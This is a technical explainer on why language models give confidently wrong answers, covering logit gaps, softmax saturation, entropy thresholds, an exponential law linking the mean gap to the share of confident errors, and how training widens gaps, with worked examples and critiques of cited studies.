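# Softmax saturation and the growing confident fraction of hallucinations as language models scale

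## What does it mean for a language model to be confidently wrong?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text based on the text so far, selects one piece, appends it and repeats. When people ask these models factual questions, some of the answers are false but read exactly like true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

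A language model is confidently wrong when it puts nearly all of its probability on one false answer, such as a wrong date, and so gives that answer almost every time. If it had spread its probability over many dates, anyone who looked at the probabilities or asked again would have had reason to doubt it. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) argue in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* that confident errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger, even while the total number of errors falls.

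### From a question to the next token

Liang and colleagues tested the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 196 factual queries, including "The capital of Palau is". The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), and the model's 36 layers update these vectors in sequence. The last layer's vector at the end of the prompt is called the last hidden state, h, and has 2,048 entries in this model. Anything the model has computed about the question can affect the answer only through h.

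The LM head turns h into scores. It is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a row by h gives that token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Once training ends, the same matrix serves every question, whether or not the model ever met the fact. Softmax then converts the logits ℓ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

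$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The most important difference is the logit gap Δ, the highest logit minus the second highest. The top token is e^Δ times as probable as the second most probable token.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, all places in Palau. The right answer is Ngerulmud, the capital since 2006. Koror is the former capital and the largest town, and Melekeok is the state that contains Ngerulmud. The table gives two hypothetical sets of logits that differ only in the score for Koror.

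| Token | Logit (narrow gap) | Probability | Logit (wide gap) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koror | 2.0 | 0.547 | 8.5 | 0.9988 |
| Ngerulmud | 1.5 | 0.331 | 1.5 | 0.0009 |
| Melekeok | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

A model that always takes the most probable token gives the wrong answer, "Koror", in both cases. With the narrow gap (Δ = 0.5), Koror is only 1.6 times as probable as the right answer, but with the wide gap (Δ = 7), it is about 1,100 times as probable.

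Shannon entropy condenses the contrast into one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for three tokens it can reach at most 1.58 bits. The narrow case gives 0.476 + 0.528 + 0.370 = 1.37 bits, and the wide case gives 0.015. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, define the same quantity with natural logarithms, which would make the two figures 0.95 and 0.010. Liang and colleagues treat an answer as confident when its entropy is below 0.1, and the wide case is below that threshold in either unit. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, whose tiny probabilities add up, so a real model needs a wider gap than this three-token example to reach the same entropy. Past a gap of 7, the top probability can barely rise further, a condition called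 softmax saturation.

### Which answers count as wrong

Studies of short factual answers define a hallucination as an answer that matches none of the dataset's accepted answers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and to Natural Questions, which draws on real Google searches. Liang and colleagues also count wrong answers, on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions that supplies no passage to read. They do not state the matching rule for those runs, though in other experiments they accept any output that contains the right string.

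Matching does not distinguish errors by their cause. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word hallucination for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it. For example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 will say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, which became false after Paris 2024 but is faithful to the data. *HalluLens* would call this answer out of date, but the matching rule counts it as a hallucination, and quite possibly a confident one. Matching also does not separate facts the model never learned from facts it learned but failed to recall. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, changed the surrounding prompt, and got wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of them.

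Refusals are also hard to classify. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts a refusal as a hallucination, so a model that declines to answer with nearly all its probability on the first word of the refusal would register as confidently wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by grading answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of that paper's benchmark, also mark an answer as correct if it names the right people and then adds that the speaker isn't sure. Doubt in the wording is therefore separate from doubt in the probabilities, and entropy is calculated only from the probabilities.

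### Three rates

Three quantities describe how often a model is wrong and how often it is confidently wrong.

- The hallucination rate E is the share of questions answered wrongly. (Liang and colleagues write H for this as well as for entropy; a separate letter avoids the clash.)
- The confident fraction C is the share of those wrong answers whose output entropy is below 0.1.
- The undetectable error rate U is E times C, the share of all questions that draw a wrong answer with entropy below 0.1. "Undetectable" means undetectable from entropy; a reader with an encyclopedia would have no trouble.

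Imagine putting 1,000 questions to three models of increasing size, with invented results:

| Model | Wrong answers | Of these, entropy below 0.1 | E | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 | 8 | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 300 | 60 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Large | 100 | 40 | 10% | 40% | 4% |

The medium model makes 500 fewer errors than the small one but 52 more confident errors. From medium to large, C doubles while U falls, because confident and hesitant errors both become less frequent, but hesitant errors decline faster. A rising C therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users see more confident errors. C can rise even if the number of confident errors stays the same. If the medium model had made only 8 confident errors, as the small model did, C would still have risen from 1% to 2.7%.

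C is also sensitive to bad grading. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that "Jicheng" was marked wrong as a former name of Beijing because the answer list had only "Peking". On 301 questions from NQ-Open, InstructGPT, prompted without examples, scored 12.6% under exact matching and 71.4% under human grading. Most of that gap came from long answers, which rarely match a listed answer word for word. The problem nearly disappears when answers are limited to five tokens. Simhi and colleagues checked forty such supposed hallucinations by hand and found one for which the rule was too strict.

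Even a few such mistakes can noticeably raise measured C, though, because right answers tend to have low entropy and so tend to count as confident errors when misgraded. If a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and 30 of the wrong ones are confident, C is 10%. If the grader marks 20 confident right answers wrong, measured C becomes 50 out of 320, or 16%. A better model has more right answers to misgrade and fewer real errors, so careless grading alone could produce some growth in measured C.

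### Calibration and ranking

Two older measures, calibration and expected calibration error (ECE), describe how well confidence tracks truth. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. ECE groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points.

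*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that an error receives higher uncertainty than a non-error. AUROC therefore depends only on how answers rank by uncertainty. A perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5. C differs from both measures because it is calculated only from wrong answers and does not depend on how many right answers were just as confident.

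### Kinds of model and kinds of question

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the text of a very large corpus. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and ratings of its replies, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. This further training can make the model's probabilities less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. All twelve models in the main scaling test of Liang and colleagues are instruction-tuned.

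An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. For hallucination, the distinction that matters is whether the model learned the fact being asked about, and questions about learned and unlearned facts may be worded identically. Liang and colleagues isolated this distinction by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,600 made-up identifiers, each with its own five-digit code, and then asking in the same way about identifiers outside the set. One version of the model answered 65325 for E002000, whose assigned code was 62950, although it had no basis for giving any code.

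Models don't divide questions perfectly into those they can answer and those they can't, but the division may be sharper than one might expect. In the six-attempt test of Simhi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 66% of TriviaQA questions correctly every time and 31% never, leaving about 3% that it answered correctly only some of the time. The sampling was fairly conservative, which favours repeated answers, so the true boundary is probably blurrier.

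### Why confident errors are a practical problem

Entropy is a warning signal that takes little extra computation, because the model already calculates the probabilities. According to Villani and colleagues, it should work because the context concentrates probability on a few tokens where the training data support an answer well, while weaker support spreads probability out and raises entropy. Some alternatives compare several answers to the same question, which takes at least five runs of the model, and others need access to its internal states. A system can use a usable score to decide when to decline to answer, send the answer for checking or look up documents.

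Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores, including entropy, on four benchmarks and three models, and found that the scores' link with hallucination varied widely between settings and was often weak.

A detector that flags answers with entropy above a threshold misses every error below it, so it misses confident errors by construction. A good overall score can hide this. In the made-up-code experiment, entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.968, but about 13% of the hallucinated codes had near-zero entropy, and a threshold low enough to catch them all would have rejected 99.5% of the correct answers. On TriviaQA, Liang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.54 for entropy on the confident errors, barely better than chance. This is partly inevitable, because confident errors are defined by their low entropy.

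A language model can be confidently wrong even on questions it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used only questions the model had shown it could answer correctly, and provoked errors by rewording the prompt. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first answer token and the gap in probability between the top two tokens. Even at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were classed as certain.

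### The claim in three steps

Confident errors of some kind are well documented. Liang and colleagues give a three-step argument for why they should become a larger share of all errors as models grow.

1. Training widens the gap between the top two logits. Training rewards a model for putting probability on the token that actually comes next, and a wider gap always earns a little more. Liang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about how logits grow during training, say that the gap increases "without bound".
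2. The LM head applies wide gaps everywhere. It is one fixed linear map, and on their account it gives a question about an unlearned fact the same kind of gap as a question about a learned one. The hidden state may differ between the two, but the head's job is to predict the next token, and it has no separate output for "this is unfamiliar".
3. So C grows with model size. Larger models usually get more training, which should widen the mean gap Δ̄ on the questions they answer wrongly and push more of those answers below the entropy threshold. A short formula ties C to Δ̄, and Liang and colleagues test it on models from 0.36 to 14 billion parameters.

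E falls over the same range of model sizes. If all three steps hold, an entropy alarm misses a larger share of a model's errors as the model becomes more accurate.

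## How does the gap between the top two logits set the share of confident errors?

Liang and colleagues convert the entropy threshold of 0.1 into a cutoff Δ* on the logit gap Δ, so an answer is confident if its gap exceeds Δ*. The confident fraction C is the share of wrong answers with gaps above Δ*. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, C depends only on Δ* and the mean gap Δ̄.

### Entropy with two tokens

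Take a vocabulary of just two tokens. Softmax makes the runner-up e^−Δ times as probable as the leader, and the two probabilities add up to one. The leader therefore has probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ) and the runner-up has e^−Δ/(1 + e^−Δ). Putting these into the definition of entropy, with natural logarithms, gives

$$H = \ln(1+e^{-\Delta}) + \frac{\Delta\, e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

With no gap, the tokens are equally likely and H is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (Natural logarithms give entropy in nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.) When the gap is wide, e^−Δ is tiny, so the logarithm is almost equal to e^−Δ and the denominator is almost 1. That leaves

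$$H \approx (1+\Delta)\,e^{-\Delta}$$

Liang and colleagues approximate the entropy as Δe^−Δ, which drops a term that makes up about a fifth of the total at Δ = 4. Their approximation falls to the 0.1 threshold at a gap of 3.57. The full two-token formula falls to it at about 3.87 if the threshold is in nats, and at 4.33 if it is in bits.

### The rest of the vocabulary

Liang and colleagues found that, with a real vocabulary of around 30,000 tokens, the entropy of wrong answers falls below 0.1 only when the gap reaches about 5.0. The table compares their measurements with the two formulas, in nats. The last column uses the midpoint of each range.

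| Logit gap | Measured mean entropy | Δe^−Δ | Full two-token formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.5 | 1.39 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3.0–3.5 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 4.0–4.5 | 0.23 | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| 5.0–5.5 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 6.0–6.5 | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 7.0–7.5 | 0.013 | 0.0051 | 0.0059 |

The missing term accounts for only a small part of the difference. Even if the measured values are in bits, which would multiply the last column by 1.44, the formula's values are still lower than the measured ones in every row.

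The remaining entropy comes from the tokens below the top two. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) measured how quickly the logits of those tokens fall with rank, by running ten models on ten books and sorting the logits at each step. The r-th largest logit was close to μ − α ln r, where μ changes with the context and α averages between 1.4 and 1.7 depending on the model. After softmax, probability falls with rank as r^−α. At α = 1.6, the hundredth token is about 500 times less probable than the second, but there are many tokens at such low ranks.

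This rule gives a rough estimate of the cutoff, the gap Δ between the top two logits at which entropy falls to 0.1 nats. If the tokens from the runner-up down follow the rule with α = 1.6, the runner-up holds only about a quarter of the probability not assigned to the leading token, and the cutoff is about 5.9. Most of the extra entropy comes from tokens ranked 3 to 100. At a gap of 5, tokens below rank 100 contribute about an eighth of the total entropy. Increasing the vocabulary from 30,000 to 150,000 tokens moves the cutoff by less than 0.01.

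The estimate is higher than the measured 5.0, probably because it uses an average slope. Narashiman and colleagues found that steeper slopes tend to occur with lower entropy, so a confident answer probably has fewer likely alternatives than a typical answer does.

The same gap can therefore occur with different entropies, so a single cutoff is an approximation. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the rank correlation between gap and entropy was only −0.16 to −0.23 for six older models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A correlation of −1 would mean that a wider gap always came with lower entropy. This is little evidence about a cutoff near 5, though, because 95% of the gaps in each model were below 1.8. At such narrow gaps, entropy depends largely on how many other tokens have substantial probability.

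Liang and colleagues allow for some of this variation by measuring a separate cutoff for each model and benchmark. The cutoffs run from 4.62 to 6.81, and the highest is for SmolLM2-360M (0.36 billion parameters) on TriviaQA. On that benchmark, SmolLM2-360M has a wider mean gap than Qwen2.5-0.5B (1.25 against 0.86), but a smaller share of its errors are confident (0.1% against 0.3%). Those percentages represent only about one and four answers, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it illustrates how the tokens ranked below the top two can matter more than the gap.

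### From a cutoff to a share of errors

Given a cutoff, C is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a wider gap:

$$C = \Pr(\Delta > \Delta^*)$$

So far this is true for any distribution of gaps. To get a number from the mean gap, one also needs the distribution's shape, and Liang and colleagues take it to be exponential. In an exponential distribution, small values are the most common, and the share of values above x is e raised to the power −x/mean. With a mean gap of 2, for example, 37% of wrong answers have a gap above 2, 14% have one above 4, and 5% have one above 6. Setting x to the cutoff gives the law:

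$$C = \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^*}{\bar{\Delta}}\right)$$

Liang and colleagues write it as C = exp(−c/Δ̄), with a constant c that should equal Δ*.

C falls exponentially with the ratio of the cutoff to the mean gap, so each doubling of Δ̄ multiplies C by a smaller factor. With a cutoff of 5, C is 0.7% at a mean gap of 1, 8% at 2, and 29% at 4. The first doubling multiplies C by 12 and the second by only 3.5. The mean gap would have to reach 7.2 for half of all errors to be confident.

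These figures depend on the entropy threshold of 0.1. Lowering it to 0.033 would raise the cutoff to about 6.25, going by the measured entropies. C would then drop from 19% to 12% for a mean gap of 3, and from 0.7% to 0.2% for a mean gap of 1. A stricter definition of confidence therefore lowers C everywhere but raises the ratio of C in wide-gap models to C in narrow-gap models from about 28 to about 65.

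### Two models on TriviaQA

Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion parameters, answered 480 of 1,500 TriviaQA questions wrongly. Its mean gap on those answers was 3.01 and its cutoff was 4.75, so the cutoff is 1.58 mean gaps from zero. The law gives

$$C = e^{-4.75/3.01} = e^{-1.58} = 0.206$$

The measured value was 0.198. In numbers of answers, the law predicts 99 confident errors and the measured share corresponds to 95. (Liang and colleagues also give 21.2% for the same model and benchmark, which would be 102.)

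Qwen2.5-0.5B got 1,234 questions wrong, with a mean gap of 0.86 and a cutoff of 5.50. Here the cutoff is 6.40 mean gaps away:

$$C = e^{-5.50/0.86} = e^{-6.40} = 0.0017$$

The measured value was 0.003, nearly twice the prediction, but the counts are small. The model made about four confident errors, while the law predicts about two.

Most of the difference between the two models comes from the mean gap. If Qwen2.5-14B had the smaller model's cutoff of 5.50, its C under the law would still be 16%.

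### The fit across models

Liang and colleagues make the same comparison for 12 models from four families (Qwen2.5, Falcon3, SmolLM2 and Mistral) on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. With each model's own cutoff, the predictions account for 88% of the variation in log C across 21 points (r² = 0.88). The ratio of predicted to measured log C averages 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

A ratio of logarithms can understate how far off a prediction is. For Falcon3-1B on NQ-Open, the ratio is 0.66, but the prediction is seven times too high. The law predicts about 18 confident errors among 1,306 wrong answers, and the model made about 3, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The table shows this case and five others. Its fourth column uses each model's own cutoff, and its fifth uses 5.87, the constant Liang and colleagues obtained by fitting all the points together.

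| Model and benchmark | Δ̄ | Δ* | C predicted from Δ* | C predicted from 5.87 | C measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TriviaQA | 0.86 | 5.50 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-1B, NQ-Open | 1.26 | 5.38 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 1.59 | 5.25 | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 2.61 | 4.88 | 15.4% | 10.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 3.01 | 4.75 | 20.6% | 14.2% | 19.8% |
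| Qwen2.5-14B, NQ-Open | 4.02 | 4.62 | 31.7% | 23.2% | 27.8% |

The law fits noticeably better with a separate cutoff for each model and benchmark than with a single constant, although Liang and colleagues call it universal, which suggests one constant for every model. Across the 21 points, r² is 0.88 with separate cutoffs and about 0.8 with a single constant. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, using the single constant of 5.87 gives a predicted C of 0.142 against the measured 0.198, so it misses more than a quarter of the confident errors.

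The fitted constant is also 17% above the 5.0 that Liang and colleagues expected from the entropy measurements. They attribute the difference to the tail of the gap distribution, which is not exactly exponential, but the spread of the gaps suggests that the tail would push the constant below 5.0. In the three models for which they report it, the standard deviation of the gaps is 1.06 to 1.24 times the mean, whereas the two are equal in an exponential distribution. A larger spread usually means a heavier tail, with more wide gaps, which would raise C and so lower the fitted constant.

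Two features of the data look like better explanations. The individual cutoffs average 5.29 rather than 5.0, and the fit gives most weight to models with narrow mean gaps, which tend to have high cutoffs. With that weighting, the average cutoff is about 5.5.

Second, five of the points are each based on fewer than five confident errors. One error more or fewer would change log C considerably, and these points strongly influence the fit. Refitting the published values without them gives a constant of about 5.3 and an r² of about 0.9. This supports the law, although excluding points because C is low biases the constant downwards.

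The test omits three of the 24 pairings of twelve models with two benchmarks. All three involve SmolLM2 models, the 0.36-billion-parameter model on NQ-Open and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on both benchmarks. Their C is 0.1% in one case and 0.0% in the other two. A fit to log C cannot include a model with no confident errors, because zero has no logarithm. Without the mean gaps for these runs, we cannot tell whether the law would have predicted values so close to zero. At a cutoff of 5, a C below 0.1% would require a mean gap under about 0.7, narrower than any of the 21 that Liang and colleagues list.

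### Are the gaps really exponential?

Liang and colleagues checked the shape directly with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest distance between two cumulative curves, one from the data and one from the proposed distribution. It then gives the probability, or p-value, of a distance at least that large if the proposed distribution were correct. On TriviaQA, the results were:

| Model | Standard deviation / mean | p-value against an exponential |
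|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.06 | 0.0024 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.24 | 0.00061 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.14 | 0.092 |

At the usual 0.05 level, the test rejects an exact exponential for the two smaller models and not for the largest.

If each test used all of the model's wrong answers, the p-values imply largest distances of about 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06, so the exponential fits all three models about equally well. The largest model made the fewest errors, which gives its test less power, so the p-values are not good evidence that the distribution becomes more exponential with size. Standard p-values are also too high when the exponential's mean is estimated from the same data, because fitting the mean moves the curve closer to the data. If the mean was estimated that way here, a corrected test would probably reject the exponential for Qwen2.5-14B as well.

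Rounding may explain part of the misfit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's outputs in two 16-bit number formats, including BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Of the 59 prompts whose outputs differed between formats, 30 had a top-two gap of exactly zero in BF16 at the step examined. All 21 cutoffs in the data of Liang and colleagues are multiples of 1/16, the spacing between BF16 numbers from 8 to 16. This suggests that their gaps come from rounded logits, though searching for cutoffs in steps of 1/16 would produce the same pattern. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, rounding logits to the nearest sixteenth or eighth would by itself make between 4% and 7% of the gaps exactly zero. A smooth exponential has no such cluster at zero, so the test would count the cluster as a departure.

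A general result about random draws also suggests that the gap should be roughly exponentially distributed. If many numbers are drawn independently from a distribution with an exponential upper tail, the gap between the two largest is itself exponential, with a mean equal to the scale of that tail. The rule that Narashiman and colleagues found for ranked logits describes such a tail, with α as its scale. They measured α at 1.56 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.66 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The mean gaps on wrong TriviaQA answers are smaller but of the same order, at 0.86 and 1.15 respectively.

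The argument is only suggestive, because the logits in a language model are not independent draws. It also cannot explain the growth in C. In the GPT-2 family, α rises only from 1.43 to 1.49 as model size increases twelvefold, while Δ̄ on TriviaQA more than triples from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model.

Evidence from ordinary text generation supports the same conclusion. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, recorded the top-two gap at 2.6 million steps while three models answered maths and science questions. Near zero, the share of gaps below x was almost proportional to x, rising by 6 to 17 percentage points per nat. An exponential distribution is also nearly linear near zero, and one with these slopes would have a mean gap of 6 to 17 nats and a median of 4 to 12. The measured medians ranged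 from 4 to 19.

The agreement is rough, and it comes from gaps close to zero, where many distributions are nearly straight, but C depends on gaps near 5. The data also cover every generated token, including many that the preceding text makes almost certain, which is probably why these gaps are so much wider than the mean gaps on wrong answers (0.86 to 4.02).

### What the predictions have in common with the data

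The test with individual cutoffs checks the shape of the gap distribution. Liang and colleagues call it parameter-free because they fit no constant to the measured values of C, but both Δ* and Δ̄ come from the same outputs as C. Because Δ* marks the gap at which entropy crosses 0.1, C is roughly the share of gaps above Δ*, whatever the distribution. The prediction adds only the assumption that an exponential distribution with the observed mean has the same share above the cutoff.

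Even that test is weak for large models. A bell curve folded at zero has a much thinner tail than an exponential, but with the mean gap and cutoff of Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, it predicts a C of 20.8%, almost the same as the exponential's 20.6% and close to the measured 19.8%. Smaller models have cutoffs further out in the tail, which makes the two shapes easier to tell apart. For Qwen2.5-3B, the folded bell curve predicts 0.8% and the exponential 3.7%, against a measured 4.9%. The exponential is clearly closer, and its prediction is too low, as it would be if the true tail were slightly heavier.

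The law would fit equally well whether longer pretraining, instruction tuning or something else had widened the gaps and raised Δ̄ from 0.86 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 3.01 in Qwen2.5-14B.

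## Why does training widen the logit gap, and does the widening stop?

Pretraining repeatedly scores a model on how well it predicted the next token of a text. The score is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token t that actually came next. Written in logits, it is

$$L = -\ln p_t = -\ell_t + \ln \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to any logit ℓ_i is p_i, the probability of that token. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is therefore

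$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i} = y_i - p_i$$

where y_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, so each logit gets a push equal to its target minus its predicted probability.

In the narrow-gap example about Palau, Koror had a probability of 0.547, Ngerulmud 0.331 and Melekeok 0.122. If a training text continues with Ngerulmud, the pushes are +0.669 on Ngerulmud, −0.547 on Koror and −0.122 on Melekeok. Adding these numbers directly to the logits would put Ngerulmud ahead of Koror by 0.72. Every later occurrence of the fact widens the gap, but by less each time, because the push shrinks as the probability of Ngerulmud approaches one. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly one, so the push never reaches zero.

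When a wrong token has the highest logit, the same rule narrows the gap. In the wide-gap example, where Koror had 0.9988, the pushes on Koror and Ngerulmud are almost −1 and +1, about as strong as they can be. Training therefore corrects a confident error strongly if the fact appears in the training text. Because training never rewards a wide gap on a wrong answer, any growth in the mean gap Δ̄ on wrong answers must be a side effect, through weights that those questions share with others.

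Training can widen the logit gap in two ways. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) explains that each step pulls the target token's row of the LM head toward the hidden state and pushes the other rows away. Because a logit is the dot product of a row and the hidden state, it can also grow when the earlier layers lengthen the hidden state or turn it toward the row.

### When the gap can grow forever

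Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed a linear classifier trained on data that a flat boundary divides perfectly into two classes. No finite set of weights minimises the loss on such data, because scaling up any weights that classify everything correctly always lowers it further, so gradient descent keeps widening the logit gap. They proved that the weights grow without limit, like the logarithm of the number of steps t, while the loss falls as 1/t.

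A single gap is enough to see where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are two tokens and one of them is always right. Once the gap Δ is wide, the probability of the wrong token is about e^−Δ, and so is the push, up to a constant. The gap then obeys

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} \propto e^{-\Delta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{\Delta} \propto t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \approx \ln t + \text{constant}$$

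This is very slow growth. Reaching a gap of 7 takes 7.4 times as much training in total as reaching a gap of 5.

In language, unlike in this dataset, the same words can have several continuations. "My favourite pet is a" may be followed by "dog" or "cat". Averaged over all occurrences of a context, the push on a token's logit is how often the token follows that context minus its predicted probability, so the push is zero when the two are equal. If one token follows 90% of the time and another 10%, the gap between their logits settles at ln 9, or about 2.2.

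*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proved a general version of this for an output layer trained on fixed context vectors. The logit gap between two tokens that both follow a context in the training data settles at the logarithm of their odds, and only the gaps to tokens that never follow the context keep growing. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) finds the same split when training shapes the context vectors too. As the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, one part of the logits stays finite while a margin over the unseen tokens grows without limit.

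The top-two gap can grow forever only in contexts with a single continuation. For most purposes, a very rare alternative has nearly the same effect as none, since a gap of 5 already corresponds to odds of 148 to 1. Thrampoulidis's theorem also assumes a model flexible enough to get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on its training text. A language model with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens is unlikely to be that flexible.

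### The one-third law

Liang and colleagues cite Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that the gap grows without bound. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* studies the LM head in isolation. In its model, a fixed random "teacher" matrix turns an input of 32 random numbers into 128 logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. The input stands in for the last hidden state, and the probabilities stand in for the true frequencies of next tokens. A "student" matrix of the same shape learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

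The most important quantity is the inverse temperature β, which is the standard deviation of the logits. As β increases, the probabilities go from nearly even to peaked. The teacher's β is fixed at β*, while the student's changes during training.

Liu and colleagues noticed that a student starting from zero quickly turned its rows to point the same way as the teacher's, and after that mostly lengthened them. They therefore assumed that the student's matrix is always a scaled copy of the teacher's, which leaves β as the only thing to learn. Each input's gap is then βg, where g is the gap that the input would have at β = 1. Their derivation uses an expansion from statistical physics and covers all the tokens, but keeping only the top two gives the same powers:

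1. Once β is large, the student is almost certain of the right token on most inputs, and these contribute next to nothing to the loss. What remains comes from near-ties, inputs with g below about 1/β.
2. Suppose the values of g are spread smoothly down to zero, with density ρ there. If the teacher is very sharp, the loss on one input is ln(1 + e^−βg), and averaging over inputs gives L ≈ (π²/12) ρ/β. The loss is proportional to 1/β because the share of near-ties is.
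3. The gradient, the rate at which the loss falls as β rises, is then proportional to 1/β².
4. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the gradient, so

$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta^3 \propto \tau \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3}, \quad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

Here τ is dynamic time, the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and developers usually lower it as training goes on, so a late step adds less to τ than an early one.

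This growth is faster than logarithmic because the inputs always include near-ties. In a finite, perfectly separable dataset, even the hardest example eventually has a wide gap, and the push to widen gaps further becomes exponentially small. Widening a gap from 5 to 7 takes 2.7 times as much training under the one-third law, compared with 7.4 times under the logarithm.

The law assumes that near-ties are reasonably common, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to verify for language models. Cooper and colleagues recorded gaps that were spread smoothly down to zero, which offers some support. But those gaps came from the models' own predictions, and the assumption is about frequencies in text.

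### Where the law stops

Step 2 treated the teacher as infinitely sharp. With a finite β*, the push on β is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2} - \frac{1}{\beta^{*2}}$$

When β is half the teacher's value β*, three-quarters of the original push remains. At nine-tenths, 19% remains, and at β = β* there is none. The student's spread then equals the teacher's, and training stops widening it. The one-third law therefore describes the middle of training, when β is already large but still well below β*.

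Within that stretch, the simulations fit the theory fairly well. With β* = 100, the loss fell as β^−1.15 and the gradient as β^−2.26, both a little steeper than predicted. When Liu and colleagues trained students at the best learning rate, β grew with an exponent of 0.38. They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Each image in that task has one right label, and the target is as sharp as possible. The network's loss fell with an exponent of 0.35, and the spread of its logits grew with an exponent near 1/3.

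For text, the middle stretch may be short. Liu and colleagues take 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the average entropy of the next token. For 32,000 independent Gaussian logits to have entropy that low, their standard deviation must be at least 6.87. In the same Gaussian model, the low-temperature regime, where the law can hold, starts at about 4.55. So β* is only about 1.5 times the starting value, and at the one-third rate β would reach it by the time τ had grown by a factor of 3.4. The stretch could be longer, because real logits are not Gaussian and 6.87 is a minimum, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the growth to continue over many orders of magnitude.

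### What happened in Pythia and OLMo

Liu and colleagues tested the law on Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints published throughout pretraining. They ran models with 70 million, 410 million, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters on the same 2 million tokens of web text, using 13 checkpoints from step 128 to step 143,000. At each position, they recorded the loss and the standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary.

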